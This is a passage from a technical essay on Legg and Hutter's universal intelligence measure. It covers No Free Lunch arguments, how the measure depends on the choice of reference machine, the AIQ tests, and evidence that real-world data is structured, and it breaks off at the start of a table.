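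Spotting a simple pattern doesn't help in every environment. In another of their examples, a questioner points at twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for each "yes". By round 13 an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the questioner, who had planned this all along, pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. The measure includes this environment but gives it less weight than the version without the gun, which has a shorter description.

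Legg and Hutter rank several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, and a longer memory or some planning raises the score further. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, ranks below the agent with the table because chess is only one environment and has a fairly long description. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by 2^−K and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it.

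Giving simpler environments more weight doesn't necessarily favor agents that repeat whatever worked before. The lever machine that rewards switching and the one that rewards repeating both have short descriptions, and the sensible and contrary agents each do well on only one of them. An agent that repeats its choice until the first failure and then alternates does well on both, scoring 9 out of 10 on the switching machine and 10 out of 10 on the repeating one. If the two machines have equal weight, this agent scores higher overall than the other two because it can find out which rule applies.

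### The reply to the No Free Lunch objection

Edmonds argued that Wolpert and Macready's theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight environments uniformly. They allow that a more general theorem might limit how high any computable agent can score, but they knew of none. They add that if such a theorem existed and people scored above the limit, this would prove that something in human thought is incomputable.

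Their answer is right but incomplete, because some uneven weightings also make all optimizers tie. These weightings, called block uniform, give equal weight to problems that have the same values in different places. Showing that the universal distribution allows a free lunch therefore requires proving that it isn't block uniform or finding a method that beats chance under it, and researchers have done both.

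### A free lunch in learning

Lattimore and Hutter proved the result for supervised learning with two labels, 0 and 1. The inputs are all strings of n bits, and the learner sees the labels of all but k of them. Under a close relative of the universal distribution, some learner has an average error below 1/2 once n is large enough. Their proof constructs one:

1. If the training labels are all 1, the learner predicts 1 for every unseen input. Otherwise it always predicts 0 or always predicts 1, whichever has the lower average error over the remaining problems. One of the two must have an error of at most 1/2, since each is right exactly where the other is wrong.
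2. The problem "every label is 1" has a weight above some fixed amount δ, however large n is. The learner makes no mistakes on it.
3. The learner can do worse than chance only on problems that are 1 throughout the training data and 0 at some unseen input. There are 2^k − 1 of these. Their programs have to specify where the exceptions are, which takes more bits as n grows, so their total weight falls toward zero.
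4. Eventually the gain from step 2 exceeds the loss from step 3.

The third step works if the unseen inputs are hard to locate. If the only unseen input were the first on the list, the description "0, then all 1s" would stay almost as short as "all 1s" no matter how long the list became.

Lattimore and Hutter call their own proposition "extremely weak". The learner may need to see nearly all the labels, and the proof guarantees only some improvement on chance. They also show that a preference for simplicity can fail badly with the wrong training data. Take the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111 and label each by its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight sees eight 0s. The simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. With training examples picked by coin toss, the simplest function that fits is very likely the correct one. (With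 so few strings, the choice of reference machine could upset this. They expect such quirks to disappear above about 1,000 inputs for any natural machine.)

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) draws the broader conclusion that a preference for simple labelings is enough for learning on simple data. This conclusion does not settle whether real data are simple.

### A free lunch in search

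For optimization, Everitt and colleagues proved that the universal distribution allows a free lunch whenever the search space is large enough. Their proof compares two problems, each with a value of 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. Matthew Streeter had earlier shown that the distribution allows a free lunch under more technical conditions.

In problem f, the 1 is at the first point. A short program can specify f, and its length is at most a constant c, whatever the size of the search space. In problem g, the 1 is at a point that takes a long program to describe. Such a point must exist because there are |X| problems of this type, one for each position of the 1, but by Kraft's inequality at most |X|/2 programs are log₂|X| − 1 bits or shorter. At least half of the positions therefore need longer programs.

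When log₂|X| − 1 is greater than c, f is simpler than g and has more weight. Because f and g have the same values in different places, this difference in weight means the distribution isn't block uniform. By Igel and Toussaint's theorem, some optimizer then beats another under some performance measure. If c is 20 bits, the proof requires a search space of more than 2^21 points, about two million. With 2^30 points, about a billion, f has at least 512 times the weight of g.

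That measure could be one that nobody cares about, so Everitt and colleagues proved a second theorem for optimization time, the number of tests needed to find the maximum. They showed that after some series of results, two untested points have different chances of being the maximum, so an optimizer gains by testing the more likely one first.

### Needles in haystacks

Favoring simpler environments provides only a limited free lunch. Everitt and colleagues proved that under the universal distribution, the expected number of tests needed to find a maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the search space for any optimizer.

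The cause is a class of problems that are easy to describe but hard to solve. A *needle-in-a-haystack* function is 0 at every point except one, the needle, where it is 1. Problems f and g are both of this type. Every test that misses the needle returns 0, which gives no hint of where the needle is. With 1,023 points and all positions equally likely, any optimizer needs (1,023 + 1)/2 = 512 tests on average.

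Yet a needle function has a short description, which only has to specify that there is one needle and where it is. If the first part takes 20 bits and the position takes 10, the total is 30 bits, compared with about 1,023 for a patternless function on the same points.

The needle functions' total weight also stays roughly the same as the search space grows. When the number of points doubles, there are twice as many needle functions, but each has half the weight because describing its position takes one more bit. In the example, their share of the total weight stays at about 2^−20, or one in a million. They therefore add at least 2^−20 × (|X| + 1)/2 to the expected number of tests, which is about 0.0005 for 1,023 points and about 477,000 for a trillion points.

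Another proof gives the same kind of limit for optimizers that a computer can run. A short program can simulate the optimizer on every possible problem and print one where the optimizer finds the maximum last. That problem's description consists of the short program and the optimizer's code, so its weight doesn't shrink as the search space grows. The limit can be very loose. For an optimizer with 100 bits of code, Everitt and colleagues put the limit's constant at around 2^−100, so the search space would need about 10^30 points before the limit required even one test.

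The paper treats such constants as mainly of theoretical interest. But optimizers can still differ greatly when the number of points they must test grows in proportion to the search space. One that tests 1% of the points on average and one that tests 40% are both consistent with the theorem. The theorem limits how efficient the best optimizer can be, while a score depends on the differences between optimizers. The needle functions contribute little to those differences, except where some positions are simpler than others.

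### Easy questions or likely ones?

Hibbard questions whether the simplest environments should count most. Occam's razor favors short programs as explanations of what an agent has seen. In Legg and Hutter's measure, however, the programs are the environments used to test the agent. Longer programs are harder tests, so arguably they should count more.

Hibbard also gives two reasons for giving simpler environments more weight. On an infinite list, the weights have to approach zero as complexity increases. Short programs are also more probable, for example because they turn up more often in sequences of coin tosses. Someone who reads the weights as probabilities will want common situations to count for more, even if they are easy, while an examiner will want more hard questions because able candidates all solve the easy ones.

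Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment with a long description is complex, but it can still be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of hypotheses about the world, not of good strategies. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) instead explores weighting tasks by difficulty, which depends on the complexity of an acceptable strategy.

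Conversely, the needle functions have short descriptions but no quick solutions. Weighting simple environments heavily therefore doesn't always mean weighting easy ones heavily.

Hibbard points out that a finite number of environments determines nearly the whole score. This is true of any infinite list of environments whose weights have a finite total, so it isn't an objection to favoring simplicity in particular. The number of environments that matter could still be uncomfortably small. Hibbard also worries that lucky early moves in a few simple environments could count for more than good decisions in hard ones. He proposes using only environments whose programs are between a minimum and a maximum length. The minimum keeps a few tiny programs from dominating the score, and the maximum makes the list finite, so longer programs can even have more weight than shorter ones.

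### A score that no one can compute

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above one million bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity.

Legg and Hutter accept that nobody can calculate their score exactly. They see it as a definition that practical tests can only approximate, and compare it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and no one can check for every possible pattern. But if randomness meant passing a particular set of tests, someone could build a sequence that followed a pattern and still passed them all. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable substitute that also counts a program's running time.

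This defense works only if the approximations are good, and being close on average may not be enough. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies approximations of *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts a sequence by applying the universal distribution to possible programs. An environment of complexity K has a weight of only about 2^−K in the average error, so a large error there barely changes it. The paper proves that an approximation with an average error of η can have an error of roughly η × 2^K on a particular environment. If the average error is 0.001 and the complexity is 20 bits, the error on that environment can be about 1,000, up to a constant factor. An approximate intelligence measure may likewise be accurate overall and still give the wrong scores to agents that do well mainly in complex environments.

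### Does the proposal merely assume a prior?

Wolpert says that work claiming to refute the No Free Lunch theorems with algorithmic information theory "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" and then finds differences between algorithms under that prior. He cites Lattimore and Hutter's paper as an example and says its result is completely consistent with the theorems.

He is right that the free-lunch proofs assume the universal distribution, so they can't show that it is the correct one. Lattimore and Hutter would reply that equal weights are also an assumption, and a strange one, because they make a sky that has been blue for a thousand years as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

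Ebtekar and colleagues give a stronger reply, a guarantee that holds no matter how the data arise. It applies to a predictor that assigns probabilities to each next bit and receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred. The penalty is one bit when p is 1/2 and two bits when p is 1/4.

Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of all programs, giving a program of length L bits a weight of about 2^−L. The probability it assigns to any data is therefore at least 2^−L times the probability that program assigns. If the penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the data, Solomonoff induction's total penalty exceeds the program's by at most L bits. For example, if a 300-bit program predicts a sequence well, Solomonoff induction's total penalty is at most 300 bits higher, which averages to at most 0.0003 bits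 per prediction over a million predictions.

The guarantee holds for every sequence, including patternless ones. It doesn't conflict with the No Free Lunch theorems because it is relative to how well short programs predict, and on most sequences no short program predicts much better than chance.

A rival with a long program could still win by a wide margin. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the predictor access to all the information its user already has, such as a copy of the internet. A long program then counts as short if a brief command can retrieve it. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*, which takes many thousands of characters to write out but only one line to download. With this access, a rival's lead is at most the additional information its code contains about the data, plus a constant that depends on the reference machine. A program containing next year's sports results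 would win, but nobody can write it. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions a similar adjustment to Legg and Hutter's measure, in which a tester calculates complexity relative to knowledge of the world.

With this guarantee, the user can prefer short programs without assuming that the world is simple, as long as doing about as well as any predictor within reach is enough. But the guarantee covers prediction, where a mistake adds some bits of loss and the sequence continues. The player who says yes in round 13 can't recover from the mistake. The guarantee also doesn't help an optimizer looking for a needle, because the optimizer learns a point's value only by testing that point. It therefore supports Legg and Hutter's weights only indirectly. It explains why an agent might expect simple patterns, but not why the agent's score should depend mostly on simple environments.

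### Tests that approximate the measure

Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoid calculating complexity by using the coin-toss version of the weights. The test generates random programs, lets the agent interact with each one, and averages the rewards. Short programs come up more often, so the average needs no explicit weights.

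This saves an enormous amount of computing. The C-test, from 1998, asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and rates each question's complexity. According to Legg and Veness, rating a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion others. The C-test also isn't interactive, so it can't measure how well an agent explores.

The AIQ programs are written in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. They stop and discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, since there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and a random bit in each program determines whether their sign is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Hernández-Orallo and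 Dowe had suggested this baseline in *Measuring universal intelligence*.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which ignores everything it sees.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far.
3. Q(0), a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation.
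4. Q(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

This was the expected order. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model of the world took longer to learn, but the order of the others didn't change. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. Letting it use more of its history helped only up to a point.

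The sampled programs also provide some evidence on whether the measure is too easy. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, and the authors found those with fewer than five uninteresting. But programs of 20 symbols or more still had a significant share of the weight, because there are many of them, though each is very unlikely. By 30 symbols, the authors often couldn't understand what the environment was doing.

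A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), closely matched the original results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but got different values for MC-AIXI. This makes the score least certain for the agent closest to the theoretical ideal. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) applied the test to an agent that learns with a neural network. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues) introduced a different test for frontier AI models, which draws on the same theory but measures how well a model compresses and predicts data.

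Legg and Veness describe experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in environments of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' random structure suited the algorithm. If so, the result reflects the choice of environments more than the relative intelligence of people and Q-learning.

AIQ's results agreed with what Legg and Veness expected, but this supports the measure only modestly, since they tested six agents whose order was fairly predictable. The ranking held under several small changes, such as a different number of symbols and a different order of rewards and observations. But all of these versions used BF as the reference machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that a single reference machine provides only one data point.

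## Who decides which environments are simple?

Whoever picks the reference machine decides which environments are simple, because a program that takes ten symbols in one language can take a thousand in another. The invariance theorem limits how much the shortest program lengths can differ between two universal machines, but the limit is so loose that changing the machine can still change how agents rank.

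### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x

The constant depends on the two machines but not on x. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove the main step by building a universal machine from a numbered list of all machines:

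1. The universal machine counts the zeros at the start of its program until it reaches a 1.
2. If there are e zeros, it runs the rest of the program on machine number e.
3. Any program for machine e therefore also works on the universal machine once someone puts e zeros and a 1 in front of it. This makes it e + 1 bits longer, whatever it produces.

Two universal machines can each run the other's programs if an interpreter is added as a prefix, such as a Python program that runs programs written in Lisp. This limits how much longer an environment's shortest program can be on either machine than on the other.

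Kolmogorov expected the complexity estimates from different "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That difference is small enough to ignore for the text of *War and Peace*, which takes millions of bits to describe. But he doubted that anyone could single out one machine without "explicit arbitrariness".

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in this field deal with the problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Such theorems exist for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching machines changes the limit on Solomonoff induction's errors only by a constant, and a few hundred extra errors in a million predictions hardly matter.

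An intelligence score can depend heavily on the choice of machine, because program length is in the exponent of each environment's weight. If an environment's shortest program is 100 bits longer on one machine than on another, its weight differs by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* rescales the weights to sum to 1, which can add another factor of 2^100, for a total of up to 4^100.

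The score depends mostly on environments with short programs, where the constant matters most. The constant is negligible for long programs, but environments with long programs have almost no weight. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (2024) likewise notes that the constant can distort the complexity of short strings.

Changing the length of an environment's shortest program by even one bit can reverse a ranking. Agent A from the earlier example scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the shortest programs for the two environments are 2 bits and 1 bit long, the weights are 1/4 and 1/2, and B wins by 0.425 to 0.375. If both programs are 2 bits long, A wins by 0.3 to 0.275.

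### A machine that measures only chess

A designer can make any object simple by building it into the machine. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that for every string there is an optimal machine on which its complexity is zero.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) considers a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine running random programs produces this string with probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Müller then defines a second machine that prints the string if its program is "0" and passes the rest of the program to the ordinary machine if it starts with "1". The second machine is universal because it can still run every program the ordinary machine can, but it produces the string more than half the time.

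Hibbard had already used this kind of construction against Legg and Hutter's measure. His Proposition 1 states that for any environment, some universal machine gives it a weight of one half and gives all the others a combined weight below any positive number one chooses. For example, some universal machine gives chess against a fixed opponent a weight of one half and all other environments together less than one millionth.

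1. Start with an ordinary universal machine.
2. Choose a number n such that 2^−n is less than one millionth. Here n = 20 is enough.
3. Build a new machine that reads programs as in the table below.
4. Chess now has a program of one bit, so its weight is 2^−1 = 1/2.
5. Every other environment needs 21 zeros in front of its old program, which divides its weight by 2^21. The old weights summed to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality, so the new ones sum to at most 2^−21, or about one in two million.

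| Program | What the new machine does | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs the chess environment | 1/2 |
| 1 to 20 zeros, then a 1 | never finishes | 0 |
| 21 zeros, then any program p | runs p on the ordinary machine | at most 2^−21 |

An agent's score is now half its performance at chess, plus less than one millionth. Deep Blue, which ranked below a simple learning agent in Legg and Hutter's ordering, would now rank near the top. The invariance theorem still holds, since the complexity of every environment other than chess has risen by only 21 bits.

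The same proof applies to any two agents that each beat the other in some computable environment. One machine ranks the first agent higher, and another ranks the second higher. This is true even of AIXI, Legg and Hutter's top-ranked agent. A machine can also give half the weight to Hibbard's environment that defeats AIXI, and then another agent can outscore AIXI.

### When AIXI and the measure use different machines

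AIXI maximizes expected reward, and after each observation it shifts weight toward the environments that made the observation likely. Legg and Hutter's score is the expected reward under the weights AIXI starts with, so AIXI scores highest by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound.

But the definitions of AIXI and the score each include a reference machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if the two machines are the same. Leike and Hutter constructed two kinds of weights that show what can go wrong otherwise, assuming that rewards count less and less over time or stop counting at some point.

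The first kind is the *indifference prior*, which applies to an agent with a finite lifetime. Suppose the agent gets ten pulls on two levers. The machine reads the first ten bits of every program as switches, one for each pull. If a switch is 1, the machine swaps the levers for that pull. It then runs the rest of the program as usual.

When coin tosses generate the programs, each pull has an independent 50% chance of a swap, so the agent can't use earlier pulls to predict the next swap. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and is optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

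This restores the tie from the No Free Lunch theorem. Every computable environment still has some weight, because the machine runs an environment unchanged when given ten zeros followed by that environment's old program. The tie lasts only for the lifetime built into the machine, so the choice could matter again on an eleventh pull.

The second kind, the *dogmatic prior*, does not require a fixed lifetime. It favors one computable policy, such as "always pull lever 1". Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows this policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the reward is zero forever.

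Suppose the added environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. If AIXI pulls lever 2, there is a 100/101 chance that it never earns anything again. Even if it otherwise earns the maximum reward of 1, its expected reward is only about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps pulling lever 1 as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

Experience can't correct this, because the added environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations until AIXI pulls lever 2, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1. Even if lever 1 gives a reward once in ten pulls and lever 2 gives one every time, AIXI never learns that lever 2 is better. A dogmatic prior can also hold AIXI to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, though random guessing would get about half right.

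Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the score:

- On any machine chosen for the measure, some version of AIXI scores as close to the minimum as one likes. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy a terrible policy for as long as the rewards matter.
- If AIXI's machine is fixed instead, someone can rig the measure. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, and an agent that starts differently scores almost 1.
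- Any computable policy comes as close as one likes to the highest score on some machine. This is true even of an agent that does nothing.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They are right about what can be proved for all machines, but this doesn't settle whether the machines people would actually choose produce absurd rankings. When Legg and Veness ran a test using the BF language, six agents ranked in the expected order.

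Leike and Hutter also mention a partial remedy for the agent, called BayesExp. It explores more than AIXI, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. It does this by taking actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. The measure stays the same, so BayesExp could still rank last on a rigged score.

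### Scores that someone has worked out

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's sum in general, but Alexander and Pedersen (2024) calculate it exactly for some agents in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*. They use rewards from −1 to 1, so each environment has a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign.

A machine is *symmetric* if every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both, so its results cancel out and its score on a symmetric machine is exactly 0, as Alexander and Hutter had proved earlier. They also showed how to turn any universal machine into a symmetric one.

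Symmetry gives the scale a sensible zero, but it leaves most of the choice of machine open. A symmetric machine could still give nearly all the weight to chess and a version of chess that rewards losing.

Alexander and Pedersen then break the symmetry for a single environment μ. They give μ a program of one bit and its mirror image a program of two bits. For an agent that ignores rewards, everything else still cancels out, and the score is

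(1/2 − 1/4) × V(agent, μ) = V(agent, μ)/4

Let μ be an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 at the start and nothing afterward. Every agent that ignores rewards then scores 0.25. If we swap the lengths of the two programs, these agents score −0.25. Changing each program's length by one bit therefore changes the agents' scores by half a point, even though no agent can affect its reward in μ.

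In their main example, μ is a "Garden of Eden". The agent gets a reward of 1 at the start and loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action. One agent has a 1% chance of taking that action on each turn, and another has a 99% chance. After ten turns, the probability of still having the reward is about 90% for the first agent and 10^−20 for the second. But in an endless game, both lose it with probability 1, so both score 0.

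Alexander and Pedersen propose separating the two agents with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. They acknowledge that counting later rewards less would also work, though Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided that. The tie therefore comes more from the endless game than from the machine. The machine makes these agents' scores depend only on the Garden of Eden.

They expect critics to call the machine contrived. In reply, they conjecture, without giving an example, that more familiar machines lead to similar paradoxes, which are hard to exhibit because the sum is so hard to calculate.

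### Is there a natural machine?

A machine with chess or a million coin tosses built in seems unnatural, so the obvious fix is to allow only natural machines. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that natural programming languages would agree on which strings are simpler, even if they disagreed on exact program lengths. But it is hard to define "natural" without choosing a favorite language.

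Müller tried to identify unnatural machines by measuring how easily machines imitate each other. These may be the machines that are hard to imitate. The machine with the million coin tosses needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate it.

Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. After reading a bit, the machine treats the rest of its program as some other machine would, so each bit is a step from one machine to another. This random walk visits only universal machines. If it spent a stable share of its time at each one in the long run, those shares would not depend on where the walk started and would be natural weights for the machines.

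Müller proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless chain of universal machines in which each machine leads to a slightly modified copy of itself, with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. A walk that starts at the beginning has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever.

A second proof uses renaming. Permuting the strings that a universal machine prints gives another universal machine, and the walk treats both alike. The shares would therefore have to make infinitely many strings equally likely, which is impossible for the same reason that an infinite list of environments cannot have equal weights.

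Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but renaming turns each of these sets into another that is just as good. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for the same reason. For instance, a description of a box of gas could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and there is no reason to prefer either order.

The proofs cover only Müller's own method, and the broader conclusion assumes that all renamings are equally natural. Few people would accept that a code that scrambles every description is as natural as one that doesn't, but rejecting it requires a judgment that the mathematics doesn't supply.

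Averaging over all machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that any computable weighted average of the universal distributions of all universal machines is the universal distribution of some universal machine. Conversely, every universal distribution is such an average. A designer who averages must choose weights for the machines instead of choosing one machine, and the range of possible results is exactly the same.

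### Short translations and ordinary languages

Another repair is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short prefix. If both prefixes have at most ten bits, no environment's weight can differ between the two machines by more than a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, which excludes the machine with a million coin tosses built in.

But Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their own bad machines also have fairly short prefixes. To run ordinary programs, the machine with the indifference prior needs a prefix as long as the agent's lifetime, which is 100 bits for 100 steps with two actions. The machine with the dogmatic prior in the lever example needs a prefix of 7 bits. In the other direction, the ordinary machine mainly needs a description of itself and the policy, and "always pull lever 1" has a short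 description. So machines that agree to within Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits could include some that make all agents equal for hundreds of steps.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that using the universal distribution replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People could still write programs in their favorite languages and run them through interpreters.

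If laboratories agreed on a reference machine, their scores would be comparable, as lengths are when measured in the same unit. Agreement also suits the prediction guarantee, which needs only a small constant. But changing the reference machine, unlike changing the unit of length, can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

Hibbard proposes a more practical fix. Besides limiting program length, he would have testers write environments in an ordinary programming language, without recursion and with a fixed amount of memory.

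The choice of programming language affects which environments count as simple more than the length limits do. Suppose a machine is rigged to run chess whenever a program starts with a 1, ignoring the remaining bits. If each program counts separately, half of all programs of any given length run chess, whatever the minimum length. Ordinary languages have no such shortcut because their designers wanted them to be useful for many purposes. But the designers still had to decide which operations to build in, and those operations let some environments be written as shorter programs than others.

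Hibbard introduces this bias deliberately. In his version, actions and observations are numbers, and the language includes arithmetic. Short programs that mix arithmetic with if-then rules tend to respond in similar ways to similar actions, so an agent can use what happened in one situation to predict what will happen in a similar one. Hibbard chose these features because people describe the physical world largely with numbers and predict it best with numerical programs. His case for the language therefore depends on whether the physical world has this kind of order.

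## Is the real world structured enough to justify unequal weights?

The real world is structured enough to rule out equal weights, and many of its problems share patterns that a single method can use. But the evidence doesn't show that one particular weighting, such as Legg and Hutter's, is the right one. These are separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. One dataset is enough to establish this, if it has a property that almost no uniformly sampled dataset would have.
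2. Real problems are regular in a way that a learner can use. Showing this takes a method, fixed in advance, that beats chance on problems from many unrelated fields.
3. Real problems follow one particular weighting, such as 2^−K on a certain reference machine. Showing this takes a representative sample of problems in which each level of complexity turns up about as often as that weighting predicts, while rival weightings fit worse.

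A world could be non-uniform without being regular. If it always drew from the same million patternless datasets, the assumption of uniform sampling would be false, but a learner who hadn't seen those datasets before would find nothing in them to use.

### What compression rules out

Compression gives a simple test of uniform sampling. Fewer than one string in 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) has a program at least 100 bits shorter than itself, by the same counting argument that showed most strings are complex. So if someone compresses a dataset by 100 bits, including the length of the program that restores it, uniform sampling almost certainly didn't produce it.

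Real data pass this threshold easily. Suppose an English article has 10,000 characters, each stored in eight bits, for a total of 80,000 bits. The first bit of every ordinary letter or punctuation mark is always 0, so leaving it out saves 10,000 bits. Even if the program that restores those bits takes 2,000 bits, the net saving is 8,000 bits. Under uniform sampling, the chance of saving at least that much is below 2^−7999, or about 10^−2408.

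That saving doesn't help a learner, though. Every scrambled version of the article has the same wasted bits. If all the scrambled versions were as likely as the original, the weighting would be block uniform and all learners would still tie at predicting the unseen characters. For some learners to do better than others, the weighting must also depend on the order of the characters.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested both points with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. It reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB, including the code for decompression. Under uniform sampling, the chance of compressing either one this far is less than 10^−1,000,000,000. When they shuffled the data at random, the reviews compressed to only 836.7 MB and the speech to 9.69 GB, so the original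 order alone made the compressed reviews 53% smaller and the compressed speech 14% smaller.

They also compressed labels, which are closer to what a learner has to predict. A trained classifier gives each possible label a probability p, and a standard coding method can store the correct label in about log₂(1/p) bits. With two equally common labels, storing the labels for 100,000 cases normally takes 100,000 bits. A classifier that gives each of its guesses a probability of 90%, and is right 90% of the time, reduces this to about 47,000 bits. If the classifier itself takes 20,000 bits to describe, the total is about 67,000 bits.

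Goldblum and colleagues got real savings of this kind on most of the tables of data they tried and on two standard collections of labeled photographs. They had balanced the tables to make every label equally common, so the savings had to come from how the labels relate to the inputs.

One of their experiments bears on whether unrelated problems share usable patterns. They turned tables about subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into images, with one pixel per column, then trained a small network designed for photographs on these images. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually related. The network still predicted well on these images, where a pixel's position meant nothing.

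### Simple laws in physics

Physics offers a reason why such patterns exist. A grayscale picture with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms, and an arbitrary rule for recognizing cats would need a separate probability for each. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters recognize cats quite well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attribute this to three features of physical laws:

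- The formulas are of low order. They rarely multiply more than two to four variables together.
- The laws are local, so things directly affect only their immediate surroundings.
- The laws are symmetric, for example because they are the same at every place and time.

They use air pressure readings from a microphone to show how much these features reduce the number of parameters. Without restrictions, a formula for the probability of any series of 1,000 readings could have infinitely many parameters. If the formula multiplies at most two readings together, it has 501,501. If only successive readings interact, it has 2,000, and if the same rule also applies at every moment, it has three. With similar restrictions, the standard model of particle physics needs only 32 parameters.

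This supports Hibbard's choice of a test language with arithmetic. Locality is also one reason to expect the limits on steepness that break ties between optimizers. But it doesn't follow that every dataset is simple. Lin and colleagues warn that discarding some of the variables, or observing only a complicated function of them, usually produces "a mess". Whether locality helps depends on the application. They expect drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them more than random functions do. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

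The argument also doesn't rule out equal weights, because a short law need not produce patterns. A billion fair coin tosses obey a very short law, which is local because no toss affects another and symmetric because every toss follows the same rule. But this law makes every sequence of results equally likely, which is the uniform weighting. Short laws therefore explain why the world's patterns take so few parameters to describe, but only data, such as the compression results, can show that the patterns are there.

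### Random inputs, simple outputs

Many natural processes turn one thing into another, as when a chain of RNA folds into a shape. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, asked which outputs such a process produces most often if its inputs are random. They derived an approximate limit on the probability of an output x:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

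Here K(x) is the output's estimated complexity, based on a compression method, and a and b are constants that depend on the process. The idea behind the limit is that common outputs are easy to describe:

1. Someone who knows the process can run it on every input and list the outputs with their probabilities.
2. A good code then gives common outputs short names. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a name of about 11 bits.
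3. If the process itself is also easy to describe, the process and the name together form a short description of the output.
4. An output without a short description therefore can't be common.

They tested the limit on several simulated systems, and the most common outputs were simple in four of the five below.

| Process | Random inputs | Outputs | Share of outputs that take half the inputs | Value of a |
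|---|---|---|---|---|
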